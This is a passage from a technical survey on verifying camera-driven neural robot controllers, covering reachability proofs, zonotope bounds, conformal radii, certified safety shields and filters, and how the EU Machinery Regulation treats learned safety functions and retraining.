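Somebody also has to write down the set P, so a faster verifier would not be enough. For the housing cell, P should contain every image the camera could take while the fixture is within 5 mm of its usual place. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that no equation gives the camera image for a physical state. The aircraft networks avoid this problem because their inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe P with a few inequalities.

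Letting each pixel vary independently, as in the queries about image classifiers, is a poor substitute. If a dark fixture moves slightly against a bright table, some pixels along its edge change from dark to bright. A set of images that allows every pixel to change that much independently would consist almost entirely of noise that no camera would record. A verifier would probably find a counterexample in that noise, but it would not show that the policy could fail in the plant.

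A robot also acts many times in a row, and each command changes the next image. To prove that the arm never hits the fixture, a verifier has to follow the whole loop from state to image to command to new state. Any imprecision in one step carries over to the next.

### Putting an image generator in the camera's place

One way to work around the missing equation is to train a second network to generate the image for a given state. A verifier can then analyse this image generator, the controller and the equations of motion as a single chain.

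In work first posted in December 2025, Geng and colleagues trained a generator that turns two state variables into a 96 × 96-pixel greyscale image. The training gave extra weight to the pixels that most affect the controller's command. They tested the method on a simulated braking car and three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Earlier image generators also took random numbers as input, to vary the picture. The verifier had to allow for every value of those numbers, although they had no physical meaning. Geng and colleagues removed these inputs, which made the verifier's bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Even so, the image generator and controller together caused 67 to 78 percent of the remaining imprecision on average. For the braking car, the verifier reached no verdict on more than half of the starting conditions within its 800-second limit.

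A generator without random inputs always produces the same image for the same state, but a real camera's images of the same car vary with light and weather. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett give the generator extra inputs for such physical conditions, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges.

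They tested their verifier on an emergency-braking task, with starting distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s. They divided these starting conditions into 10,000 cells and checked each one:

| Image generator | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older greyscale generator with random inputs | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator with physical inputs | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

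The collisions are weak evidence about the controller. With the brakes fully on, the simulated car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so from a speed of v m/s it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. In almost a third of the starting conditions, the obstacle is closer than this stopping distance.

The complete result in the first row took the equivalent of six weeks on one H100 chip, for a system with two state variables and images of 32 × 32 pixels. It also applies to the older, less faithful generator, whose pictures score 0.449 for similarity to simulated camera frames, where 1 means identical. The new generator's pictures score 0.823. Almost all the undecided cells in the second row are ones that Akinwande and colleagues have not analysed yet.

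More accurate perception networks were harder to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for a simple network of 98,000 weights that estimates the distance from the image. For a network of 1.73 million weights that uses attention, the main mechanism in transformers, it proved 10 cells safe. But the larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so a plant might have to use a worse controller to get a proof.

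A robot cell would also need more state variables. Dividing each of two variables into 100 intervals gives 10,000 grid cells. The position and orientation of a single loose housing take six variables, which would give a trillion grid cells at the same resolution. Splitting grid cells only where necessary reduces that number, but the arm's joints and the other parts in view add more variables.

Even a complete proof would apply only to images that the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated frames, and the proof does not show that a real camera's images stay within the same range. A reflection on the lens or a tool left on the table may produce an image outside that range. Geng and colleagues suggest estimating statistically how far the real system departs from the modelled one. In their braking test, the two differed by an average of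 about 4.5 percent of the range of each state variable. An engineer could add a safety margin to cover that difference, but the overall claim would then depend on sampling as well as proof.

### Following a set of values through a network

In August 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich took a different approach in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. They asked the narrower question of how much a robot's next commands can change if a fixed camera shifts slightly, and did not model the camera.

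Their method follows a whole set of values through a network at once. It represents the set as a zonotope, which has a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are the directions in which the values can vary:

Z = {c + Gβ : every entry of β is between −1 and 1}.

For a single number, a zonotope can be an interval, such as [−1, 3] when c = 1 and G = 2. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long.

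A linear layer turns each input x into Wx + b. The zonotope can follow this step exactly, with Wc + b as the new centre and WG as the new matrix. A ReLU is harder because it bends the set at zero, and the result may no longer be a zonotope. The method therefore encloses the result in a slightly larger one. If the input ranges from l to u and crosses zero, the calculation uses a slope and an offset:

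λ = u / (u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

It multiplies the old centre and matrix by λ, adds μ to the centre, and appends a new column of size μ to cover the error. For the interval [−1, 3], the slope λ is 0.75 and the offset μ is 0.375. The new centre is 0.75 × 1 + 0.375 = 1.125, and the values can vary by 0.75 × 2 + 0.375 = 1.875 on either side, so the enclosure is [−0.75, 3]. A ReLU never gives a negative number, so the true range is [0, 3] and the enclosure is a quarter too wide.

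This slack accumulates from layer to layer. Katz and colleagues use a tiny network with two ReLUs whose output always equals its input, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is between −1 and 3, the true output is too, however many copies of this network follow one another. The computed enclosure grows with every copy:

| Copies in a row | Computed enclosure | Width compared with the true range |
|---|---|---|
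| 1 | [−1.75, 3.75] | 1.4 times |
| 2 | [−2.94, 4.94] | 2.0 times |
| 3 | [−4.79, 6.79] | 2.9 times |
| 10 | [−96, 98] | 49 times |

A verifier can remove the slack by treating negative and positive values of x separately, because each ReLU is linear on either side of zero. But splitting every ReLU in a large network this way leads back to 2ⁿ cases. Without splitting, the enclosure for a deep image network soon becomes too wide to be useful.

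### Thirty-two numbers between the image and the policy

Huang and colleagues therefore apply zonotopes only to the part of the policy that comes after the image network. Their design has three main steps:

1. **Freeze the image network.** An existing network, trained on ordinary photographs, turns the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera into 1,024 numbers. A linear layer compresses these to 32. After some initial training of that layer, both parts stay fixed.
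2. **Measure the effect of camera shifts.** Huang and colleagues shifted the fixed camera slightly in simulated scenes and recorded how much the 32 numbers changed. They chose 0.240 as a limit that should cover the largest change in about 95 percent of cases. The set to follow is thus a box in which each of the 32 numbers can vary by 0.240 either way.
3. **Shrink the enclosure.** During training, a zonotope carries this box through the rest of the policy to the next 10 commands, each of which has seven numbers. The training reduces the sum of the usual imitation error and w × max(0, ρ − r), where ρ is the relative width of the enclosure and r is a target. The weight w rises while the enclosure is wider than the target.

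The policy then learns to imitate the demonstrations while reacting less to differences within the box. To make this work, Huang and colleagues used a small policy network and replaced its smooth units with ReLUs. The compression to 32 numbers was also essential. When they trained the same way with all 1,024, the best policy succeeded in only about half of its attempts, and tighter targets reduced success to zero.

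The main experiment used a task from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in many of the robustness tests. The robot had to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer. The camera could turn by up to 1 degree about each of three axes and move by up to 1 mm in each of three directions. Turning matters more, since 1 degree shifts the view by about 17 mm at a distance of one metre. These limits are a better match for slow drift in a camera mount than for a knock.

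### From 200 sampled shifts to a radius

Huang and colleagues used conformal calibration to measure how much the commands changed. They took 200 starting situations and drew one random camera shift for each. They compared the policy's commands with and without the shift at 16 moments per situation. The score for each situation was the largest change in any command, excluding the signal that opens and closes the gripper.

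They then put the n scores in order and took the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the accepted risk and the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 scores and a risk of 1 percent, 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, so k is 199. The 199th score, the second largest, is the radius.

If a new situation and camera shift come from the same distribution as the old ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places among the old scores. The chance that it is no larger than the 199th smallest is therefore at least 199/201, or just over 99 percent. This argument requires no knowledge of how the network works.

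The 99 percent is an average over all the sets of 200 scores that the researchers could have drawn. The true figure for any one set has about a 40 percent chance of being below 99 percent and a 9 percent chance of being below 98. A radius for 99.9 percent would need at least 999 starting situations.

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of continuing to train the same policy, with three runs of each. A smaller radius means the camera shift changed the commands less.

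| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Imitation, plus similar commands for shifted views | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Imitation, plus a penalty for the worst case a search finds | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Imitation, plus shrinking the enclosure | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

Shrinking the enclosure gave the smallest radius in every run. In 100 further situations, 99 to 100 percent of the scores were within that radius. The closest competing method, searching for worst cases, fell below the required minimum of 85 percent task success in its first run.

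Commands in LIBERO normally range from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.111 is about 11 percent of the largest possible command. Huang and colleagues do not convert the radius into millimetres.

The 85 percent success requirement matters because a policy that hardly reacts to its camera would have a very small radius but be useless. In a separate test on ten LIBERO tasks, with one run each, the new training reduced the radius by a median factor of 2.03. But on seven of those tasks, no policy reached 85 percent success, with or without the new training. Success with an unshifted camera fell on six of the ten, in one case from 60 to 30 percent. On the bowl task, the radius in this test was slightly larger with the new training, at 0.293 compared with 0.250. The improvement in the main experiment is therefore good evidence that the method works on one task, but weak evidence that it works generally.

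### What the proof covers

Huang and colleagues prove that if the 32 numbers stay inside a given box, the commands stay inside the computed enclosure. This holds for every point in the box, including points nobody sampled.

The enclosure is still very loose. A search for the point in the box that changed the commands most was restarted 50 times. For the policies trained to shrink the enclosure, the strongest attack it found changed a command by 0.10 to 0.19, depending on the run, while the enclosure allowed changes of 1.7 to 3.3. The median ratio of the enclosure's limit to the attack's change was about 16, and the true worst case is somewhere between them. For the other three kinds of training, the enclosure allowed changes in the hundreds and the ratio was over 500.

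A ratio of 16 is a large improvement, but if commands can only range from −1 to 1, an enclosure that extends 1.7 or more either side of its centre rules out little or nothing. The proof is mainly useful as a training signal. The strongest attack on policies trained only by imitation changed a command by 0.62 to 0.76, about four to six times as much as on policies trained with the proof, so that training made the policy steadier.

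Huang and colleagues used sampling, not proof, to connect the camera to the box. The 32 numbers stayed within the fixed box in only 76 to 100 percent of test cases, depending on the run. The researchers say the missing step is a guaranteed way to calculate the range of the 32 numbers from a range of camera positions. That calculation would again need a mathematical link from the scene to the pixels.

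The radius of 0.111 comes entirely from sampling and does not depend on the enclosure. A plant could therefore calculate such a radius for any policy whose commands it can record, including a VLA with billions of weights, though it would have to recalibrate after retraining the policy.

The guarantee also assumes a new random camera shift for every starting situation. In a factory, a loose camera bracket may slip once and stay in its new position. If that is one of the rare positions that affect the policy badly, the commands may exceed the radius cycle after cycle, instead of about once in a hundred. Real brackets may also tend to sag in one direction, which the uniform random shifts in the experiment don't represent.

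The radius concerns changes in commands, not collisions or task success. Huang and colleagues measured it at moments from runs with an unshifted camera. Once a changed command moves the arm off the path it took in those runs, the next images and commands change too, and the policy may correct the error or make it worse. A change of 0.1 might be harmless while the arm carries a housing across open space but ruin the placement when the housing is just above the fixture. To turn the radius into a claim about safety, an engineer would also have to work out how large an error the cell can tolerate at each point in the cycle.

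## Putting the provable part in a small safety module

Much of the difficulty in verifying a camera-driven policy comes from the images. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this difficulty by splitting the policy into two networks, a design they call FEARL. A large network processes the camera image and the written instruction. A much smaller one takes a summary from the large network, along with readings from a few distance or position sensors, and chooses the robot's action. Engineers need to verify only the small network, and they can write its safety rules as inequalities on physical quantities, as with the aircraft networks.

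### Why the rule must hold for every summary

The summary is a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network has two layers of 32 units. In an indoor driving task, it receives this vector and 11 laser distance readings, then chooses whether to turn left, turn right or move forward. It has about 2,000 weights for this task. In one version of the task, the large network is SmolVLA, a compact VLA with about 256 million weights.

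One safety rule for this task is that if the three beams pointing ahead all read less than 0.2 m, the small network must not choose "forward". The rule has to hold for every possible context vector, including those the large network has never produced. Otherwise, an engineer would have to prove which vectors the large network can produce from any image, which is the problem the split was meant to avoid. Limiting each number in the vector to a fixed range gives the verifier a bounded region to search. If the large network mistakes a wall for the goal, its context vector will be misleading, but wherever the rule holds for every vector, the small network still won't drive the robot into the wall.

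This could also simplify retraining. If a plant retrains only the large network and leaves the small one unchanged, the safety result still applies, because it covers any context vector. The plant would still have to retest how well the robot does its job.

### How the certified regions are found

FEARL extends a method called ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. It works on boxes of possible inputs:

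1. Draw random points from the box and run the network on each.
2. If every point obeys the rule, mark the box as certified. If every point breaks it, mark the box as unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in half and test both halves, up to a set number of cuts.

The calculation is the same as for a run of trials without a failure. If all n points pass, we can be 1 − Rⁿ confident that at least a share R of the box is safe. In simulation, Corsi and colleagues drew 3,500 points per box and accepted up to 0.5 percent unsafe inputs. A box with a larger unsafe share has at most a 0.995³⁵⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about one in 40 million. Even with 4,000 boxes, the overall confidence stays above their target of 99.99 percent.

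"Certified" therefore means that unsafe inputs are rare, but some may exist. In an earlier paper, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) wrote that this sampling was not enough to guarantee absolute correctness. For one of their two tasks, they rechecked the certified regions with an exact verifier, which took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster. FEARL reports no such second check. The earlier study shows why one would be useful. Five of its policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the exact verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

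A small share of the possible sensor readings can also take up much of a robot's time. The indoor rules apply only when two or three neighbouring beams read below 0.2 m, on a scale up to 3 m. These readings make up about 1 percent of all possible combinations, but a robot driving along a wall may encounter them far more than 1 percent of the time. A tolerance of 0.5 percent of all combinations would be half as large as the region where the rules apply.

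### What the shield does and costs

If the robot's current inputs lie in a certified region, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a runtime check called a shield checks the action against the rules and, if it breaks one, replaces it with a safe action.

Corsi and colleagues tested this on three simulated driving tasks, one of them with two different large networks:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
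|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom network | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The shield removed every violation, but it lowered SmolVLA's success rate by almost 12 percentage points. It replaced only about one action in 90, or five or six in a run of the maximum 500 steps. Success possibly fell because the shield picks a permitted action without planning a route. The robot may turn away from an obstacle, turn back towards it and repeat this until time runs out.

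The certified share did not predict this loss, since the SmolVLA version had the second-highest share and by far the largest drop. Corsi and colleagues derive a limit on how much the shield can reduce performance, but the limit grows with the number of steps. For 500 steps and 8.8 percent uncertified inputs, the limit is at least 44 times the highest possible score, which is too high to rule out any loss.

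A simpler design that checks every action everywhere might do better on tasks like these, because checking five distance rules takes only a few comparisons. It would enforce the rules without any statistical tolerance and would work with any policy that chooses from a short list of actions. Certified regions are more useful when the check is slow. In one task of the 2024 study, a shield with 1,000 logical formulas multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40 when it ran at every step, and by 13 to 22 when it ran only outside the certified regions.

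The rules also have to be written carefully. If the beams on both sides read below 0.2 m, the indoor rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no "stop" action.

### Eighteen runs on a physical robot

Corsi and colleagues then put a version of the indoor policy on a Stretch 2, a small wheeled robot, in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 m. The robot never collided in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in five of 18 runs (27.8 percent) without it. If the shield had made no difference, all five collisions would have fallen in the unshielded runs only about 2 percent of the time, so the shield very probably helped. But by the formula for trials without a failure, the collision rate with the shield could still be as high as about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

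The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs (61.1 percent) both with and without the shield. Seven shielded runs therefore failed without a collision. The shield intervened on 7.8 percent of steps, far more often than in simulation.

The certificate for this robot is weaker than the simulated ones. Corsi and colleagues sampled only 100 points per box and report 97.6 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified inputs are unsafe. The formula above gives only 39 percent confidence in that bound from 100 points, even for a single box. The reported confidence therefore doesn't match the original method, though their extended method may calculate it differently.

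The certificate also holds only if the distance readings are accurate. The beams are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 cm at a distance of 20 cm, so a thin table leg could stand between two beams undetected. When the laser gets no valid return in some direction, the software records 3 m, the same value it uses for a clear path. By contrast, industrial safety sensors normally stop the machine when they lose their signal.

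The software also averages the last three to five scans, taken at about ten per second. If an obstacle suddenly appears 15 cm away, a single old reading of 3 m keeps a five-scan average above the 0.2 m threshold. The rule would then take effect only after about half a second, during which a walking person covers 80 cm.

### From driving to handling parts

All of these tasks were navigation with three or four possible actions. An arm that places a housing needs continuous commands for six or seven joints, and many of the rules a plant needs don't concern distance. Range sensors can't detect whether a gripper is crushing a part. A force sensor could support a simple rule, such as "stop pressing above 10 newtons", but the right limit differs between a metal housing and a plastic plug. Choosing the limit may require the camera, and then the rule depends on the large network again. Corsi and colleagues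 acknowledge the same limitation, giving the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table.

Other researchers have built filters for arms with continuous commands. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, use cameras and laser scanners to map the occupied space around the arm. From the map they calculate a function h that is zero at the surface of obstacles and positive in free space. The filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while keeping

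dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the arm is to an obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. If h were simply the distance and α were 2 per second, the arm could approach at 20 cm/s from 10 cm away, but only at 2 cm/s from 1 cm away.

In simulated scenes full of obstacles, the filter raised π0.5's share of collision-free runs from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. Some collisions remained, partly because the sensors missed some obstacles and objects slipped in the gripper. Average task success rose from 49.1 to 55.5 percent because collisions had ruined many of the unfiltered runs. But on the tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5 to 39.0 percent.

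A safety filter can also reduce task success much further. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a real arm on two tasks, with 20 runs each and an obstacle in the arm's path in every run. Without a filter, π0.5 completed 30 percent of the runs on one task and 45 percent on the other, but hit the obstacle every time. With a filter, it never hit the obstacle but completed only 5 percent of the runs on each task. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy could not continue.

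The team then replaced most of the demonstrations with ones that took varied paths to the goal. With the filter on, success rose to between 65 and 90 percent, still without a collision. When the team switched the filter off, the retrained policies hit the obstacle in 20 to 35 percent of runs on the first task, so the filter was still needed. A plant that adds a filter to a finished policy may therefore need new demonstrations.

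*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids the unfamiliar positions by braking the arm along the path the policy has already planned. This method improved task success by up to 68 percent over filters that push the arm aside. It suits situations where a person reaches into the cell and leaves again, but if somebody has left a box in the way, the arm will stay stopped in front of it.

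### The separate safety system

Most industrial safety systems also slow or stop the robot. Like the protective stop in a conventional cell, they work whatever the policy commands, and they can limit the robot's speed, space and force. IBF Solutions explains that people and robots can share a space in several ways under the revised ISO 10218-2. One is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. Another is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure. The assessment distinguishes between clamping a person's hand and pushing their arm aside, because the arm can move away.

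Engineers judge these systems by their rate of dangerous failures per hour. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the revised standard gives this rate more weight and no longer requires a redundant design if the rate is low enough. FEARL's certificate covers a share of possible inputs, which doesn't convert into an hourly rate. The simulated indoor robot makes four decisions a second. If it encountered all inputs equally often, a 0.5 percent tolerance within the certified 78.9 percent would allow, as a rough estimate, up to 57 unsafe decisions an hour. The true number may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't show that. By comparison, the calculated rate for the Siemens emergency-stop chain was one dangerous failure in 136 million hours.

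### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Conventional safety systems can be crude, and some companies want to use AI to make them less restrictive. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a package of computing hardware, an operating system and safety software. The hardware includes a safety processor that is physically separate from the chips that run the AI and has its own power supply and clock.

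NVIDIA illustrates the system with an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, its own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. Halos adds cameras in the building and a neural network that tracks people and vehicles. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, a program on the safety processor switches off the forklift's own protection. The program switches it back on when a person enters the area or when a monitor detects that the camera images have become unreliable, for example because a light has failed.

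The program that makes this decision is a finite state machine, a fixed list of states and the events that lead from one to another, so an engineer can read and check it. But the events come from the neural network. If the network fails to detect a worker in a clear image, the forklift keeps driving with its protection off. The safety case depends on how often the network misses people. In its description, NVIDIA does not give that rate or any measurements to support its claim that safety and productivity are no longer in tension.

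At launch, the software was available only as early access. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland had inspected the forklift's safety concept and was examining the main components for "certification readiness", a step before certification. The first customer, Agility, is building parts of Halos into the system that detects people around its humanoid robot Digit.

### Safe robots that spoil parts

None of these layers ensures that a robot does its task correctly. Limits on speed, space and force would not have caught any of the packing failures in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. An arm can, for example, leave a cable on top of the product without exceeding any of these limits.

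A safety layer can also add stoppages, as the forklift in the trailer shows. A plant that buys a learned controller with a certified safety system therefore still has to run long trials of quality and cycle time with the safety system switched on. Trials with it off would overstate the output of a robot like the one in the obstacle experiment.

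## What European machinery law asks of a learned controller

European law also separates the equipment that protects people from the controller that does the work, and it is much stricter about the protective equipment. From 20 January 2027, the main law for new robot cells will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The original text gave the starting date as 14 January, but a correction changed it, as IBF Solutions notes. Member states may not block products that reached the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027.

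The Regulation lists essential health and safety requirements and makes the manufacturer responsible for meeting them. It sets no success rate or cycle time. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, compile technical documentation, declare that the machine conforms and attach the CE marking. For a robot cell, the manufacturer is normally the integrator, because a robot arm on its own has no specific application. A plant whose staff build a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer and has the same obligations.

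The Regulation doesn't require control software that people can read. Authorities can ask for the source code or "programming logic" in the technical documentation if they need it to check compliance. But the legal definition of source code covers only software in a programming language that humans can understand, so it excludes a file of network weights. The Regulation doesn't define "programming logic", so it is unclear what a manufacturer would have to provide for a visuomotor policy.

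### When a third party has to check the machine

Manufacturers can carry out the conformity assessment alone for most machinery, with the exceptions listed in Annex I. For products in Part A of that annex, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work.

Two entries in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components that a supplier sells separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. Both apply only to systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A system is therefore covered only if its behaviour evolves by itself and it performs a safety function.

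European Union legislators explain the reasons in a recital, an introductory paragraph that sets out a law's purpose. They write that such systems may be riskier because of their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. Opacity therefore matters in this law mainly when the opaque system is supposed to protect people.

The manufacturer can choose between three procedures:

- **Type examination.** The notified body examines a representative design, and the manufacturer ensures that every later unit matches it.
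- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing.
- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines one particular machine, which suits a cell that an integrator builds only once.

If the learned system is built into a larger machine, the notified body assesses only that system. If a supplier has already had a learned safety component assessed this way, the integrator doesn't have to repeat the assessment just because the component is built into a cell.

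### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most learned controllers are frozen before they reach the plant, meaning that their weights no longer change. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and specialists disagree about whether a frozen network has it.

TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) reads the Regulation's AI rules narrowly, as not covering fully trained systems. TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture of five German inspection companies. Parts of the legal text support its reading. One recital excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can't learn during use. The rules on risk assessment also refer to hazards that arise during a machine's life because its behaviour is meant to evolve.

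The testing company Intertek takes a broader view in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* (2025). It judges whether a system is self-evolving by its capacity to adapt, and a network with fixed parameters may qualify if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek points out that this question affects the vast majority of AI systems in use, because they adapt their parameters only during training.

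There are also good arguments for this view. A frozen network is just as opaque and dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. The recital that excludes software incapable of learning also describes that software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits a trained network poorly. On the narrow reading, the category might be almost empty, since few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning in a working factory.

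Intertek sells compliance services, so it would gain from the broad reading. TÜV AI.Lab's owners would also gain from more assessments, so its narrow reading goes against their interest. However, that reading helped its paper's argument that machinery law alone doesn't regulate AI well enough. The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the legislators' reasons favour the broad one.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to applying the Machinery Regulation. On 5 November 2026 it released four chapters, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The chapter on AI safety functions was not included because the editorial group had not fully agreed on a draft, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide won't be legally binding, so a court could still interpret the regulation differently.

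### A learned picker and a learned person-detector

Suppose a visuomotor policy picks up housings in a fenced cell, and a conventional light curtain and safety controller stop the arm when somebody reaches in. The policy affects output and quality, but nobody relies on it to reduce a risk. It therefore doesn't perform a safety function, so neither Part A entry applies, whichever reading of "self-evolving" is correct. If nothing else brings the cell under Annex I, the integrator can assess it without a notified body. The light curtain and safety controller are in Annex I, but their makers have normally completed the required conformity assessment before the integrator buys them.

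The integrator has to make sure that the policy has no safety role. The Regulation calls for particular attention to parts that fall or fly out of a machine, so the fence has to hold back a housing that the policy drops or throws. If the integrator removes the fence on the grounds that the policy has learned to slow down near people, the policy performs a safety function.

In the second design, a neural network watches the cell through cameras and stops the robot when a person comes close, which is clearly a safety function. Even if a frozen network is not self-evolving, the detector may still need assessment by a third party, called a notified body, because Part B of Annex I includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". The manufacturer of a Part B product can avoid using a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.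 These are European standards written to match a law, and a product that follows those published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

| Person-detector with a frozen network | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover everything |
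| Built by the integrator for its own cell | Notified body required, for the detector only | Possibly no notified body |

The last cell of the table shows a possible gap. The Part A entry explicitly includes systems that are not sold separately, but the Part B entry does not. The Regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market independently, so a detector that exists only inside one robot cell may not be a Part B product. It seems unlikely that legislators wanted a home-made detector to face less scrutiny than a commercial one, and a cautious integrator would involve a notified body anyway.

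The network that estimated obstacle positions on Neuromeka's motor line resembles the second design, because the robot slowed or stopped based on the network's output. If a company installed a similar line in Europe, the integrator would have to resolve these questions for the obstacle network but not for the policy that inserts the cables.

### Staying within the task, keeping records and allowing correction

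Annex III contains the safety requirements, some of which apply to every control system. For example, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a stop command must always take effect. A conventional safety system helps an integrator meet these requirements even if the learned policy's logic is opaque.

Three further duties apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. Only the duty to keep records is limited to systems that perform a safety function, so on the broad reading the learned picker would have to meet the other two, even though no notified body would check that it did.

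The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Conventional limits on the arm's position can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to enforce. If a technician leaves a knife on the tray and the robot picks it up, the arm may stay within every position limit while doing something nobody assessed. The integrator could reduce this risk by having the system check the object's weight or shape before the arm moves on, or by keeping people away from the arm whatever it is holding.

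Software that performs a safety function has to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. This applies to the person-detector but hardly to a picker behind a light curtain. The Regulation doesn't specify which data to record. Suppose the detector makes ten decisions a second around the clock, or about 315 million a year. At 100 bytes per decision, a year's record would take up about 32 gigabytes. Adding a 100-kilobyte image to each decision would increase that to about 32 terabytes. A manufacturer will probably prefer the short record, which shows when the detector failed to see someone but little about why.

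These records serve only to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. The duty gives plant staff no right to use them for finding faults, so an operator who wants access should include it in the purchase contract.

The Regulation requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times in order to maintain its inherent safety. This is the closest it comes to requiring a controller that people can adjust, but the duty covers only safety. If the fixture moves 5 mm and the housings land crooked without endangering anyone, the duty doesn't apply. The Regulation also doesn't explain what counts as a correction. Restoring an earlier version of the network or lowering the arm's speed limit might be enough, and neither requires understanding the network's weights.

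A related ergonomics rule requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way the people working with it can understand. A display could easily show "picking housing from tray", but giving a true reason for a motion that comes from an end-to-end network is much harder. The words "where relevant" also leave manufacturers considerable room to argue that the rule doesn't apply to a fenced robot.

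### When retraining makes the operator a manufacturer

An operator may want to retrain a controller after handover. Under the Regulation, anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" of a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the part the modification affects. The exemption for private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use does not cover plants.

A modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

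1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. As a result, the machine needs new guards or protective devices that involve modifying its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

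Retraining after handover always meets the first condition, but often fails the others:

| What the operator does | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retrains the picker for a four-pin connector, with the same speed, force and workspace | Very probably not, because there is no new hazard |
| Retrains the picker to handle open blades, which the manufacturer's risk assessment already covers | No, because the manufacturer foresaw it |
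| Retrains the picker to handle open blades in a cell without a fence, which then needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controller | Probably, if the manufacturer did not foresee it |
| Retrains the person-detector on the plant's own images, after which it misses more people | Unclear |

The last case meets the third condition because the risk has increased. But the obvious remedy is to restore the old network, which doesn't add a guard or protective device. Read literally, the definition might therefore not cover a change that makes a safety function worse.

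The Regulation addresses this danger mainly through the original design. The manufacturer has to prevent both the machine and people from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, including during a learning phase. In practice, the integrator should lock the detector's weights and could leave the picker's open for retraining. The machine also has to collect evidence of changes to its software, and a log of the safety software versions has to cover the previous five years. These records would make it hard for an operator to retrain a detector without leaving a trace.

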